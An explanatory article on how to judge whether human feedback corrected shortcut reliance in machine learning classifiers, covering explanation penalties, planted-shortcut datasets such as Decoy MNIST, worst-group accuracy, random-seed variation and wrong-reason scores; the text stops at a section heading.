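# How to judge whether a person's corrections improved a machine learning model

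## What is interactive model correction, and what could "it worked" mean?

A machine learning model learns its rule for answering from examples, without a programmer writing it down. A classifier, for example, is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into work and private or photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Interactive model correction means changing a trained model in response to a person's feedback. The person may relabel examples, mark parts of an input as irrelevant, edit features or rules, or rate the model's answers. A developer, or a routine the developer wrote, then retrains or edits the model accordingly.

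Such corrections address a weakness of learning by example. Developers usually judge a classifier by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples they held back from training. Those examples tend to come from the same source as the training data, so a pattern peculiar to that source appears in both, and a model that relies on it still scores well. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, describes a model that learned from the records of pneumonia patients that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. But using the rule to decide who needs treatment would have endangered lives.

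### The newsgroup experiment

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, diagnosed a fault in a classifier and then repaired it. They trained the classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to internet discussion groups. It was right on 94.0% of the posts held back from training. However, its individual predictions relied partly on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so that word alone was enough to classify them almost perfectly.

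Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages on each subject to estimate how the classifier would do elsewhere. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, while guessing would get 50%.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to improve the classifier. The workers were not machine learning experts and did not know that the web pages existed. Each worker saw ten posts, with ten influential words per post, and marked the words that should not matter. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten people did the first round, which produced ten new classifiers. Five people then worked on each of these, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds, and it rose further when an algorithm chose posts that together covered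 the important words than when posts were chosen at random.

In the same study, the researchers also cleaned the data by hand, removing many of the features that do not carry over to other texts. On the web pages, the classifier trained on the cleaned data scored 69.0% and the original scored 57.3%. On the held-back posts, the cleaned-data classifier scored 88.6% and the original scored 94.0%. A developer who tested only on the held-back posts would have chosen the original, even though it did worse on the web pages.

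### The correction loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides the general procedure into four steps. First, a program or a developer selects an example at random, by hand, or because the model is uncertain about it. Second, an explainer, a method for explaining a model's predictions, shows what the prediction is based on. Third, the person looks at the input, the prediction and the explanation, and gives feedback on the prediction and the reasons for it. Fourth, the developer revises the model with that feedback. The steps repeat until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

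In older forms of interactive learning, the program picks examples and a person supplies only the correct labels. That helps only where the model's answer is wrong. If the model reaches the correct category by relying on a header word, the labeller has nothing to correct. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) gives the same reason for asking people to correct the model's reasoning too, since a flawed model can reach a right answer by chance. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) is a recent example of correcting a model's reasoning about images.

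Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, surveyed 15 studies of this loop in text models. They define a bug as any contamination in learning or prediction that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. Mislabelled training examples are one source of bugs. Most of the experiments they surveyed concern another source, shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not valid reasons for it. The word "Posting" is a shortcut, and so is a coloured patch that happens to lie beside benign skin lesions in a medical image collection.

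Explainers matter here because a shortcut is hard to see in a list of correct answers. The usual output is an attribution, an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its importance to the prediction. Three explainers recur in the experiments:

- Input gradients are the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each element of the input, so a large value marks a pixel or word where a small change would move the prediction.
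- GradCAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented in *Grad-CAM*, weights the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of an image network by the gradient of the class score and sums them into a coarse heat map.
- LIME, the explainer in the newsgroup experiment, removes random parts of an input many times over, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple linear model whose weights serve as the scores.

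LIME works on any classifier. Input gradients need a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and GradCAM needs a convolutional one.

### What people can say, and how it reaches the model

The form of the explanation largely determines the form of the feedback. A person who sees only a prediction can correct the label, while someone who sees a list of words can strike some out or change their scores. For an image, the natural feedback is a rationale mask, which marks the regions that are relevant or irrelevant to the right answer. In a system that Lertvittayakumjorn and a different group of co-authors built in 2020, people looked at word clouds for the features inside a neural network and switched off the features that seemed irrelevant. Other systems collect feedback on general rules or on how similar two examples are.

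Developers can apply this feedback in three ways. The first is to edit the model's parameters directly, if people can interpret them. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, an email sorter that showed users how much each word counted towards each folder and let them raise or lower the weight. The change takes effect at once, without retraining, but its size can be rather arbitrary. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a system that changed a word's weight by 20% whenever a user endorsed the word, and note that nobody knows whether 20% is the best choice.

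A second way is to change the training data and retrain the model. This includes deleting words, as in the newsgroup experiment, fixing wrong labels, and adding counterexamples. A counterexample is a copy of an input that keeps the correct label but has random or substituted values in the part the person marked as irrelevant. This approach works with any kind of model because it changes only the data.

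The remaining option is to change the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimize. This option requires some mathematics, and many experiments on correction depend on it.

### The explanation penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the ordinary objective of a neural network. The network pays for wrong answers, as usual, and also for any sensitivity to parts of the input that a person has marked as irrelevant:

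$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\, g_{nd}^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss. The index $n$ runs over the $N$ training examples, $k$ over the $K$ classes, and $d$ over the $D$ elements of an input, such as pixels. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that class. The first sum is the usual prediction loss, which is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability.

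The middle term contains the person's correction. The rationale mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the person has marked element $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The input gradient $g_{nd}$ is the sum, over all classes, of how fast the log probability changes with $x_{nd}$, the value of that element. Squaring it penalizes sensitivity in either direction. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much reasons count relative to answers. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, which made the first two terms similar in size. The last term, with its own small weight $\lambda_2$, is a standard penalty on large parameters, where $\theta$ is all the network's parameters and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares.

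Penalising irrelevant regions is easier than rewarding relevant ones, because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient at a relevant pixel should be. A soft penalty also tolerates imprecise masks better than deleting the masked regions does. Friedrich and colleagues write the objective more generally, as a prediction error plus a weighted explanation error. This lets GradCAM or another explainer replace input gradients. Some methods use the explanation term to reward explanations that highlight relevant regions rather than penalise irrelevant ones.

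Ross and colleagues justify the penalty by reasoning that if explanations faithfully describe how the model behaves, then forcing them to fit what an expert knows should correct the behaviour as well. Much of the difficulty in judging corrections comes from not knowing whether the explanations are faithful. The mask is also limited because it can only mark what the model should ignore, whereas the pneumonia model needed to learn that asthma is relevant but has the opposite effect from the one it had learned.

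### Two datasets with a planted shortcut

To test a correction, researchers need to know what the shortcut is and where it lies. Ross and colleagues therefore built Decoy MNIST, a dataset with a planted shortcut. They started from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and placed a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the 60,000 training images, the square's grey value is $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a zero gets 255 and a nine gets 30. A model can thus predict the label from the square and ignore the handwriting. In the 10,000 test images, the shades are random.

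Friedrich and colleagues also used Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which has the same squares on images of ten kinds of clothing and other fashion items. These images are harder to classify than digits, so a model is more likely to rely on the square.

The test images in both datasets form a shortcut-free test set, meaning test data in which the shortcut is absent or assigned at random, so it no longer helps the model. Here the images still contain the squares, but their shades are random. In an ordinary test set, where the shortcut is as common as in the training data, shade would still predict the label, so a model could do well without having learned anything about digits.

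Because the position of every square is recorded, a program can generate a perfect mask for each image without human help. This makes the datasets cheap to produce, but also easier than real data, where people mark things carelessly and the shortcut may not fit inside a mask at all. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro", a shortcut that isn't confined to any one patch of the image. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) therefore introduces a benchmark with background and image-wide shortcuts as well as local ones.

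### Six claims

A developer who reports that a correction worked may be making any of six claims, and they call for different evidence.

The simplest meaning of "it worked" is that *the predictions improved*. Even this depends on the test set. The hand-cleaned newsgroup classifier, for example, did better on the web pages but worse on the posts. A model can also have high average accuracy and still fail on one group of inputs, so some evaluations report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

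Another claim is that *the reasons changed*, meaning that the attributions have moved away from the shortcut. A wrong-reason score measures how strongly an explanation highlights the region known to contain the shortcut. Reasons can change with almost no effect on accuracy. Ross and colleagues made small coloured images in which either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, gave the right answer. Their network always learned the corner rule by default, but it learned the top-row rule when they marked the corners as irrelevant. Both rules give high accuracy on the test images, so accuracy could not have distinguished the two networks.

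Attributions only describe the model, and the description may be wrong. Someone who claims that *the behaviour changed* should be able to alter the shortcut in an input, say by repainting the grey square, without changing the prediction. This is guaranteed for the words deleted from the newsgroup classifier's vocabulary, because they can no longer affect its predictions. A soft penalty on a neural network does not guarantee this. Dembinsky and colleagues say it is unclear whether closer agreement with human rationales means that a model's decision strategy has changed, and in their tests the effects depended strongly on the training objective. A change in behaviour is also not always an improvement. Slany (2025), in *Enhancing Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, found that counterexamples make a model's decision boundary more likely to move, but not reliably in a helpful direction.

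Even when the predictions, reasons and behaviour have all improved, an evaluator still has to establish that *the feedback caused the change*. Retraining alters a model anyway, and the explanation penalty can help for reasons unrelated to the mask. With every pixel marked as irrelevant, the penalty becomes a general smoothing term, which Ross and colleagues note can improve performance on new data by itself. An evaluator can check for these effects with control feedback, which puts deliberately random or irrelevant markings through the same procedure. Ribeiro and colleagues report no run in which they deleted 200 random words, about the number their workers removed under the better way of choosing posts. They do report that at least half of the workers picked 174 of those 200, which suggests that the choices were far from arbitrary but does not measure how much they contributed to the improvement.

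A correction can also fix its target but do damage elsewhere, so a developer may need to show that *nothing else broke*. For example, "host" in the newsgroup posts is both a header field and the word for communion bread, and deleting it removes both uses. Similarly, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that many repairs, each of which helps with one prediction, can together make the model worse.

The last claim is that *the gain was worth the person's effort*. The three newsgroup rounds took just under eleven minutes of work for each finished classifier, which is a small effort. Masks take more work, and the amount depends as much on engineering as on people. In the coloured-image experiment, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated images to make the network switch rules. When they included annotated images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

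## What does test accuracy show about a correction?

Most comparisons of correction methods rely on test accuracy, which is evidence of whether the predictions improved. But the same correction can raise accuracy on one test set and lower it on another, as cleaning the newsgroup data did. An evaluator can therefore conclude little from an accuracy figure without knowing how often the shortcut gives the right answer in the test data.

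### A worked example

Imagine a classifier that tells cats from dogs. In 95% of the photographs the background matches the animal, with dogs on grass and cats indoors. The uncorrected model uses only the background, so it gets 95% right. A person then marks the backgrounds as irrelevant, and the corrected model uses only the animal. It gets 92% right whatever the background, because some animals are blurred or half hidden.

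| Test set | Background matches the animal | Uncorrected model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Shortcut-free (random backgrounds) | 50% | 50% | 92% |
| Reversed backgrounds | 0% | 0% | 92% |

On the ordinary test set, the correction lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Of the 1,000 photographs, 950 have a matching background, and the uncorrected model gets exactly those right. The corrected model gets 874 of those 950 right and 46 of the other 50, for a total of 920. When the backgrounds are random, the correction raises accuracy by 42 points.

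If $p$ is the share of photographs with a matching background, the uncorrected model scores $p$ and the corrected one 0.92, so the correction raises accuracy whenever $p$ is below 0.92. If the model will only be used on photographs like the ordinary ones, the uncorrected version makes fewer mistakes. But the shortcut is often absent when the model is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink markings around lesions doctors had judged cancerous. The most accurate model on such data has to use the ink, because the doctors may have known things that the image does not show. In a clinic, the model would be helping to make that judgement, so the ink would not be there yet.

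Ordinary accuracy can therefore fall after a good correction, but a fall isn't evidence that the correction was good. Suppose a botched correction leaves the model following the background, except that it now guesses on one photograph in fifteen. It scores 92% on the ordinary test set, the same as the model that uses the animal. The difference between them shows only on the shortcut-free test set, where the botched model still scores 50%.

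### Accuracy once the shortcut stops helping

Researchers can easily build a shortcut-free test set when they have planted the shortcut themselves. Ross and colleagues trained a network that scored 96% on the test images of plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST, where grey squares provide the shortcut, it scored 99.6% on the training images but 55% on the test images. When they penalised the network's sensitivity to the squares, its test accuracy returned to the plain MNIST level.

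They found the same pattern in a table of numbers. They joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that each of 100 rows had 4 flower features and 30 tumour features, and either kind could help to predict the class. Over 350 random splits into training and test data, the network's accuracy averaged 92% with the flower features in the test data and 81% without them. After the researchers marked the flower features as irrelevant, the network scored almost the same with and without them.

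Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six correction methods on the Decoy datasets in *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023; first released in 2022). They used a simple convolutional network and gave it a correct mask for every training image. Four of the methods penalise attention to the squares and differ in the explainer they use. HINT rewards attention to the digit or the item of clothing, and the sixth method adds counterexamples with randomised squares. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

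| Network | Decoy MNIST, test | Decoy Fashion-MNIST, training | Decoy Fashion-MNIST, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images without squares | 98.8 | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| Uncorrected | 78.9 | 99.5 | 58.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 98.8 | 98.7 | 89.4 |
| GradCAM penalty | 97.4 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| Second-derivative penalty (RBR) | 99.1 | 96.6 | 87.6 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | 97.1 | 89.8 | 76.7 |
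| HINT | 96.6 | 99.0 | 58.2 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 99.1 | 87.7 |

The top row matters as much as the others because it gives the accuracy the network reaches with no shortcut to learn. The input-gradient penalty recovers all of the lost accuracy on both datasets. On the clothing images, the GradCAM penalty recovers 20.3 of the 30.8 lost points, about two thirds. It also lowers training accuracy from 99.5% to 90.2%, much as the correction in the invented example lowered ordinary accuracy. Someone who measured accuracy only on images where the square still reveals the label would have concluded that the GradCAM penalty had made the network worse.

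HINT works on the digits but fails on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding the right region is too weak to overcome the shortcut there. A network can attend to the shirt and still use the square as a shortcut. The failure doesn't show in training accuracy, which is 99.0% for HINT and 98.7% for the input-gradient penalty.

The table compares networks trained with the feedback from the start and networks trained without it. A correction usually comes later, after someone has noticed the fault, so Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, before switching the feedback on. All six methods except RBR and CDEP recovered the test accuracy. With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy dropped before rising sharply, so a test during the drop would have shown a failure.

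These results come from small networks and a shortcut whose exact position the researchers knew. On real skin-lesion images, none of the six methods raised test accuracy, even though the researchers had removed the pictures with coloured patches from the test set. Researchers can remove only the shortcuts they have found, so a model can still score well by relying on another shortcut that remains in both the training and the test images.

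### Worst-group accuracy

Evaluators without a shortcut-free test set can often still find exceptions in an ordinary one. In the invented example, 50 of the 1,000 photographs show a dog indoors or a cat on grass. The average hides these cases because they are few. Worst-group accuracy brings them out, because it is the minimum over all groups $g$:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{examples in group } g}$$

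Researchers usually define a group by a label and a value of the shortcut, such as "dog, indoors". By this measure, the uncorrected model scores 0% and the corrected model 92%, on the same test set where the uncorrected model had the higher average.

A common benchmark for this is Waterbirds. Each picture shows a waterbird or a landbird against a water or land background, and the background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95%). *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that a model trained on Waterbirds often relies on the background and then does poorly on landbirds over water. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports results for all four combinations of bird and background.

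Kumar compared three ways of training the same network. The first was ordinary training. In the second, he blurred every training picture and checked whether the trained network changed its answer. He treated the pictures where the answer changed as likely exceptions, used these guesses to sort the pictures into groups, and retrained the network so that it saw each group equally often. The third used the true groups instead. No person gives feedback on the model, so this isn't a correction in the sense used here, but an evaluator would measure a correction in the same way.

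| Group | Training pictures | Ordinary training | Guessed groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8% with the guessed groups and to 85.8% with the true ones. Whether the average rises or falls depends on the mix of test pictures. Kumar's overall test accuracy rises from 85.8% to 88.9% and 92.3%, because exceptions make up a larger share of the test pictures than of the training pictures. Weighting the four groups' accuracies by the training counts instead gives 97.0%, 96.0% and 95.3%, so on pictures mixed like the training data, the average would have fallen with each improvement for waterbirds on land.

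### What the worst-group figure requires

To measure worst-group accuracy, the evaluator has to know which groups to compare. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks define groups neatly by label and shortcut, but such clean divisions are rare in practice. The available grouping may miss the real source of the problem. If the evaluator splits the cats and dogs by background but the model relies on a watermark, accuracy can look fine in every group. Some groups in the test data may also be missing from the training data. Even with the right groups, worst-group accuracy leaves things out. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) reports that it is not enough to characterise how a model extends what it has learned to new combinations of features.

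Each group also needs enough examples. If a model gets 46 of 50 right, its estimated accuracy is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 97%. When several small groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured accuracy also tends to be too low, because it usually comes from a group whose test examples happened to be unusually hard.

Finally, evaluators need separate data for tuning. Most methods have settings, such as the weight $\lambda_1$ on the explanation penalty, which developers choose by accuracy on a validation set, data kept out of training. If that set has the same shortcut as the training data, the choice can undo the correction. In the invented example, a developer who tuned on ordinary photographs would pick the setting that scores 95%, the one that ignores the person's feedback. Ross warns of this and suggests raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction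 loss and the explanation penalty are about equal. In his experiment, test accuracy was highest in that range, and missing it by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger weight, the network did no better than guessing.

A validation set with known groups avoids this problem, but the final test must then use other examples. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group, and measures them on 50 examples. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 90% by luck. Labeling the groups for validation also takes work. Kumar notes that methods meant to work without group labels often still use them to decide when to intervene during training.

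### Two rules with the same score

If the shortcut and the real evidence never disagree on the test inputs, accuracy cannot show which one a model uses. This happens with two rules in the small coloured images of Ross and colleagues, which have 5 by 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corners all have the same colour (the corner rule) and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours (the top-row rule). In the other class, neither is true. Telling the two rules apart would require images that satisfy only one of them, and the dataset has none.

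Liu and colleagues make a similar point with a thought experiment in which the training data contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. If the task were changed from classifying birds to classifying backgrounds, every picture and numerical label would stay the same, but the background would be the right evidence instead of a shortcut. It is impossible to tell from the data alone which task the developer meant, so a person has to specify it.

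Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure, "find another explanation", that gives the person several models to choose from. It trains a network without any mask, marks the parts of the input the network was most sensitive to, and trains a new network with a penalty on those parts. It then repeats these steps:

$$A_0 = 0, \qquad \theta_i = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta, X, y, A_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = A_i \cup M_c[f_X \mid \theta_i]$$

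Here $L$, $\theta$ and $A$ are the loss, parameters and mask of the explanation penalty, and $i$ counts the rounds. $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $f_X \mid \theta_i$ stands for the input gradients of the network trained in round $i$. The function $M_c$ marks every element whose gradient is at least $c$ times the largest gradient. Ross and colleagues often set $c$ to 0.67, which marked 2 to 5% of the elements. The union sign means that elements marked in earlier rounds stay marked.

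On the coloured images, the first network learned the corner rule and the second learned the top-row rule. The mask then covered both rules, so the third network's explanations were noisy and it did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one round restored normal test accuracy without anyone marking the squares, but in some cases the networks had begun to use the squares again by the last round.

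Ross and colleagues wrote in 2017 that once accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, the procedure has covered the space of possible models. In a 2018 thesis, Ross claimed only that it may have, because it misses some models on some simple datasets. In either case, accuracy can't determine which model is best, and Ross and colleagues leave that choice to an expert who inspects the explanations.

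When training data is scarce, accuracy can differ between the two rules, but the difference reflects how easy each rule is to learn. With every pixel except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 examples, while with no pixels marked it needed almost 10,000. Marking the corners as irrelevant, which forces the network towards the top-row rule, lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross suggests that the top-row rule may be harder because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, whereas four corners can match in only 4. With a small training set, a person who had good reason to prefer the top-row rule would have seen accuracy fall after a correct instruction.

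### Underspecification and random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They distinguish this from the conflict in the cat and dog example, where a model scores higher by using the shortcut than by using the real evidence. In an underspecified problem, a good model may score just as well as a bad one, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details of training.

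One such detail is the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, that differed only in the seed. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of these photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary photographs, pairs of these networks gave different answers on an average of 16% of the images.

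The differences can also involve a shortcut that a person might want to correct. The researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and tested which noun each version matched to a pronoun. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But on sentences built to reveal gender stereotypes about occupations, the correlation between each version's associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Retraining with a new seed can therefore change how much a model relies on a shortcut, even if nobody has given any feedback. These models are from 2020 and earlier, but this problem for an evaluator does not depend on model size.

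Comparing a single run before a correction with a single run after it can therefore mislead. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.4 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, so a gain of three points could easily be chance. Averaging five runs before the correction and five after reduces this to about 1.5 points. Results can still vary when every run starts from the same trained network. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger image model from one starting point, changing only the seed and the way they initialised the new weights. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on photographs with altered contrast.

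Worst-group figures need the same care. In a further test, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and compared their accuracy across skin types. Some copies would have looked less fair than others, although all were trained the same way. To see how much of this was due to small groups, they shuffled the skin-type labels and measured the variation again. Chance could explain the spread between copies for one skin type with 437 images, but it was a less likely explanation for another with 798 images ($p = 0.03$). The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

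By this standard, the input-gradient penalty's gain of 31.1 points on Decoy Fashion-MNIST is reliable. It was measured over five runs, with standard deviations of 2.5 points before and 0.4 after. HINT's change of 0.1 points on the same data is not evidence of an effect, although five runs could have missed an effect of two or three points. Kumar's Waterbirds figures come from one dataset and a single seed. The 23.5-point rise in worst-group accuracy is probably too large to be due to the seed, but the 5-point gap between guessed and true groups may well be.

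## How can a change in the model's explanations be measured?

When two models are equally accurate on every available test set, an evaluator can still compare their explanations. The usual method is to measure how much an attribution overlaps with a person's rationale mask. Researchers call this agreement plausibility. It differs from fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that overlap measures conflate the two, because an attribution can match the mask perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

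### Overlap with a mask

The crudest measure is the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the marked region. Intersection over union (IoU) uses more of the map. The evaluator selects a fixed number of top-scoring pixels, counts those inside the marked region, and divides by the number of pixels in the selection, the marked region or both. Token F1 is a similar measure for text. It combines the share of highlighted words that a person also marked with the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted.

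These measures ignore how high the scores are. Dembinsky and colleagues mainly use Importance Mass, the share of all attribution that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{IM} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |\xi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\xi_i|}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $E$ is the set of pixels in the mask. Importance Mass depends on the size of the mask. If an attribution is spread evenly over the image, a mask covering 40% of the image gets an Importance Mass of 40%. The same score would be impressive only for a much smaller mask.

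They also report AUROC and IoU AUC. AUROC is the probability that a random pixel inside the mask scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so 50% is chance. IoU AUC averages the IoU over 101 thresholds and is higher for maps that trace the shape of the object. In their experiments, corrections improved Importance Mass and AUROC more clearly than IoU AUC, because the attribution moved onto the object but did not always fill its outline.

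### The wrong-reason score

With a mask over the shortcut, an evaluator can measure how much of the shortcut an explanation still highlights. Friedrich and colleagues define their wrong-reason score as

$$\text{WR}(X, M) = \frac{\sum b_\alpha\big(\text{norm}^{+}(\text{expl}(X))\big) \circ M}{\sum M}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 on the shortcut and 0 elsewhere, and $\text{expl}(X)$ is the attribution map for input $X$. The function $\text{norm}^{+}$ sets negative values to zero and scales the rest to between 0 and 1. Then $b_\alpha$ sets every value above the threshold $\alpha$ to 1 and all others to 0. The symbol $\circ$ means that the map and the mask are multiplied pixel by pixel, and the sums run over all pixels. Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the mean attribution over all maps in the test set.

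The score is therefore the share of the shortcut's pixels that count as highlighted. It is not the share of attribution that falls on the shortcut. An invented image of 4 by 4 pixels shows the difference. A grey square covers the four pixels in the top right corner, shown in bold, and the numbers are attributions before and after a correction:

$$\text{before: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & \mathbf{8} & \mathbf{10} \\ -2 & 2 & \mathbf{6} & \mathbf{1} \\ 1 & 4 & 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{after: } \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & \mathbf{2} & \mathbf{3} \\ 1 & 8 & \mathbf{1} & \mathbf{2} \\ 2 & 10 & 6 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 & 4 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

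The largest value in both maps is 10, so scaling divides every value by 10. The square's pixels become 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 before the correction, and 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 after it. With a threshold of 0.25, three of the four pixels count as highlighted before the correction and one does after it, so the wrong-reason score falls from 75% to 25%. The share of attribution inside the square falls from 25/41, or 61%, to 8/46, or 17%.

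The score depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.15, three pixels count both before and after the correction, so the score stays at 75% and doesn't show the improvement. At 0.35, the score after the correction is 0%, although the square still holds 17% of the attribution. The scaling also removes changes in overall size, so the score would stay the same if a correction made every attribution a hundred times smaller.

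### Skin lesions: a lower score without higher accuracy

ISIC19 is a set of about 21,000 skin-lesion images in which coloured patches lie beside some of the benign lesions. None of the six correction methods raised accuracy on these images, but Friedrich and colleagues found that several changed the explanations considerably. The figures are percentages, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches | Wrong-reason score, input gradients | Wrong-reason score, GradCAM | Wrong-reason score, LIME |
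|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4 | 93.0 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 88.1 | 94.2 | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 |
| GradCAM penalty | 88.4 | 92.3 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty (CDEP) | 87.9 | 92.3 | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 |

With the input-gradient penalty, accuracy on the images without patches went from 88.4% to 88.1%, within the variation between runs, but the wrong-reason score under input gradients halved, from 33.2% to 16.6%. The size of this fall is uncertain because the corrected networks' scores had a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

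This could be a real change that the test set cannot show. The researchers measured this accuracy on images without patches but computed the wrong-reason score on images with patches. A network might use the patch when there is one and the lesion otherwise. Stopping it from using the patch would then not change its accuracy on patch-free images. Friedrich and colleagues favour this kind of interpretation and take the lower scores as proof that the corrections are useful.

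The other possibility is that only the explanation changed. The penalty trains the network to have small input gradients on the patch, so the score under input gradients is likely to fall even if the network still uses the patch. LIME was not used in training, and the score under LIME fell only from 63.6% to 58.9%.

A second test set helps to decide between these readings. It contains the same malignant images, but every benign image has at least one patch. The uncorrected network scores 4.6 points higher on this set than on the one without patches, as expected if patches help it to recognise benign lesions. If the input-gradient penalty had stopped the network from using patches, the gap should have narrowed, but it widened to 6.1 points. Friedrich and colleagues conclude from the higher accuracy with patches that the networks still use them to some extent. The benign lesions with patches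 may also be easier to classify for other reasons, so even a network that ignores patches might show some gap. But that would not explain why the gap grew, so the second reading fits this correction better.

The evidence that the GradCAM penalty changed what the network uses is stronger. The wrong-reason score fell under all three explainers, by almost half under LIME, and the gap narrowed to 3.9 points. Explainers can give very different results for the same network. With CDEP, the score fell from 35.2% to 5.4% under GradCAM but rose from 63.6% to 67.4% under LIME.

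### HINT: higher accuracy with a higher score

On Decoy MNIST, HINT produced the opposite pattern, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6% while the wrong-reason score under GradCAM rose from 38.7% to 46.8%. HINT uses GradCAM in training, so GradCAM is the explainer under which one might most have expected the score to fall.

Friedrich and colleagues see no reason to expect a low score from HINT, because HINT does not explicitly train a network to avoid the square. GradCAM's coarse maps also have to be enlarged to fit the image, so a highlight on the digit may extend into the corner. The accuracy is better evidence here, because a network that relied mainly on the squares could not get 96.6% right on a test set without the shortcut.

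On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, HINT did not raise accuracy, but the score under GradCAM fell from 34.8% to 27.8%. An evaluator who judged HINT by the change in this score would have approved it here and rejected it where it worked.

### Overfitting to the explainer

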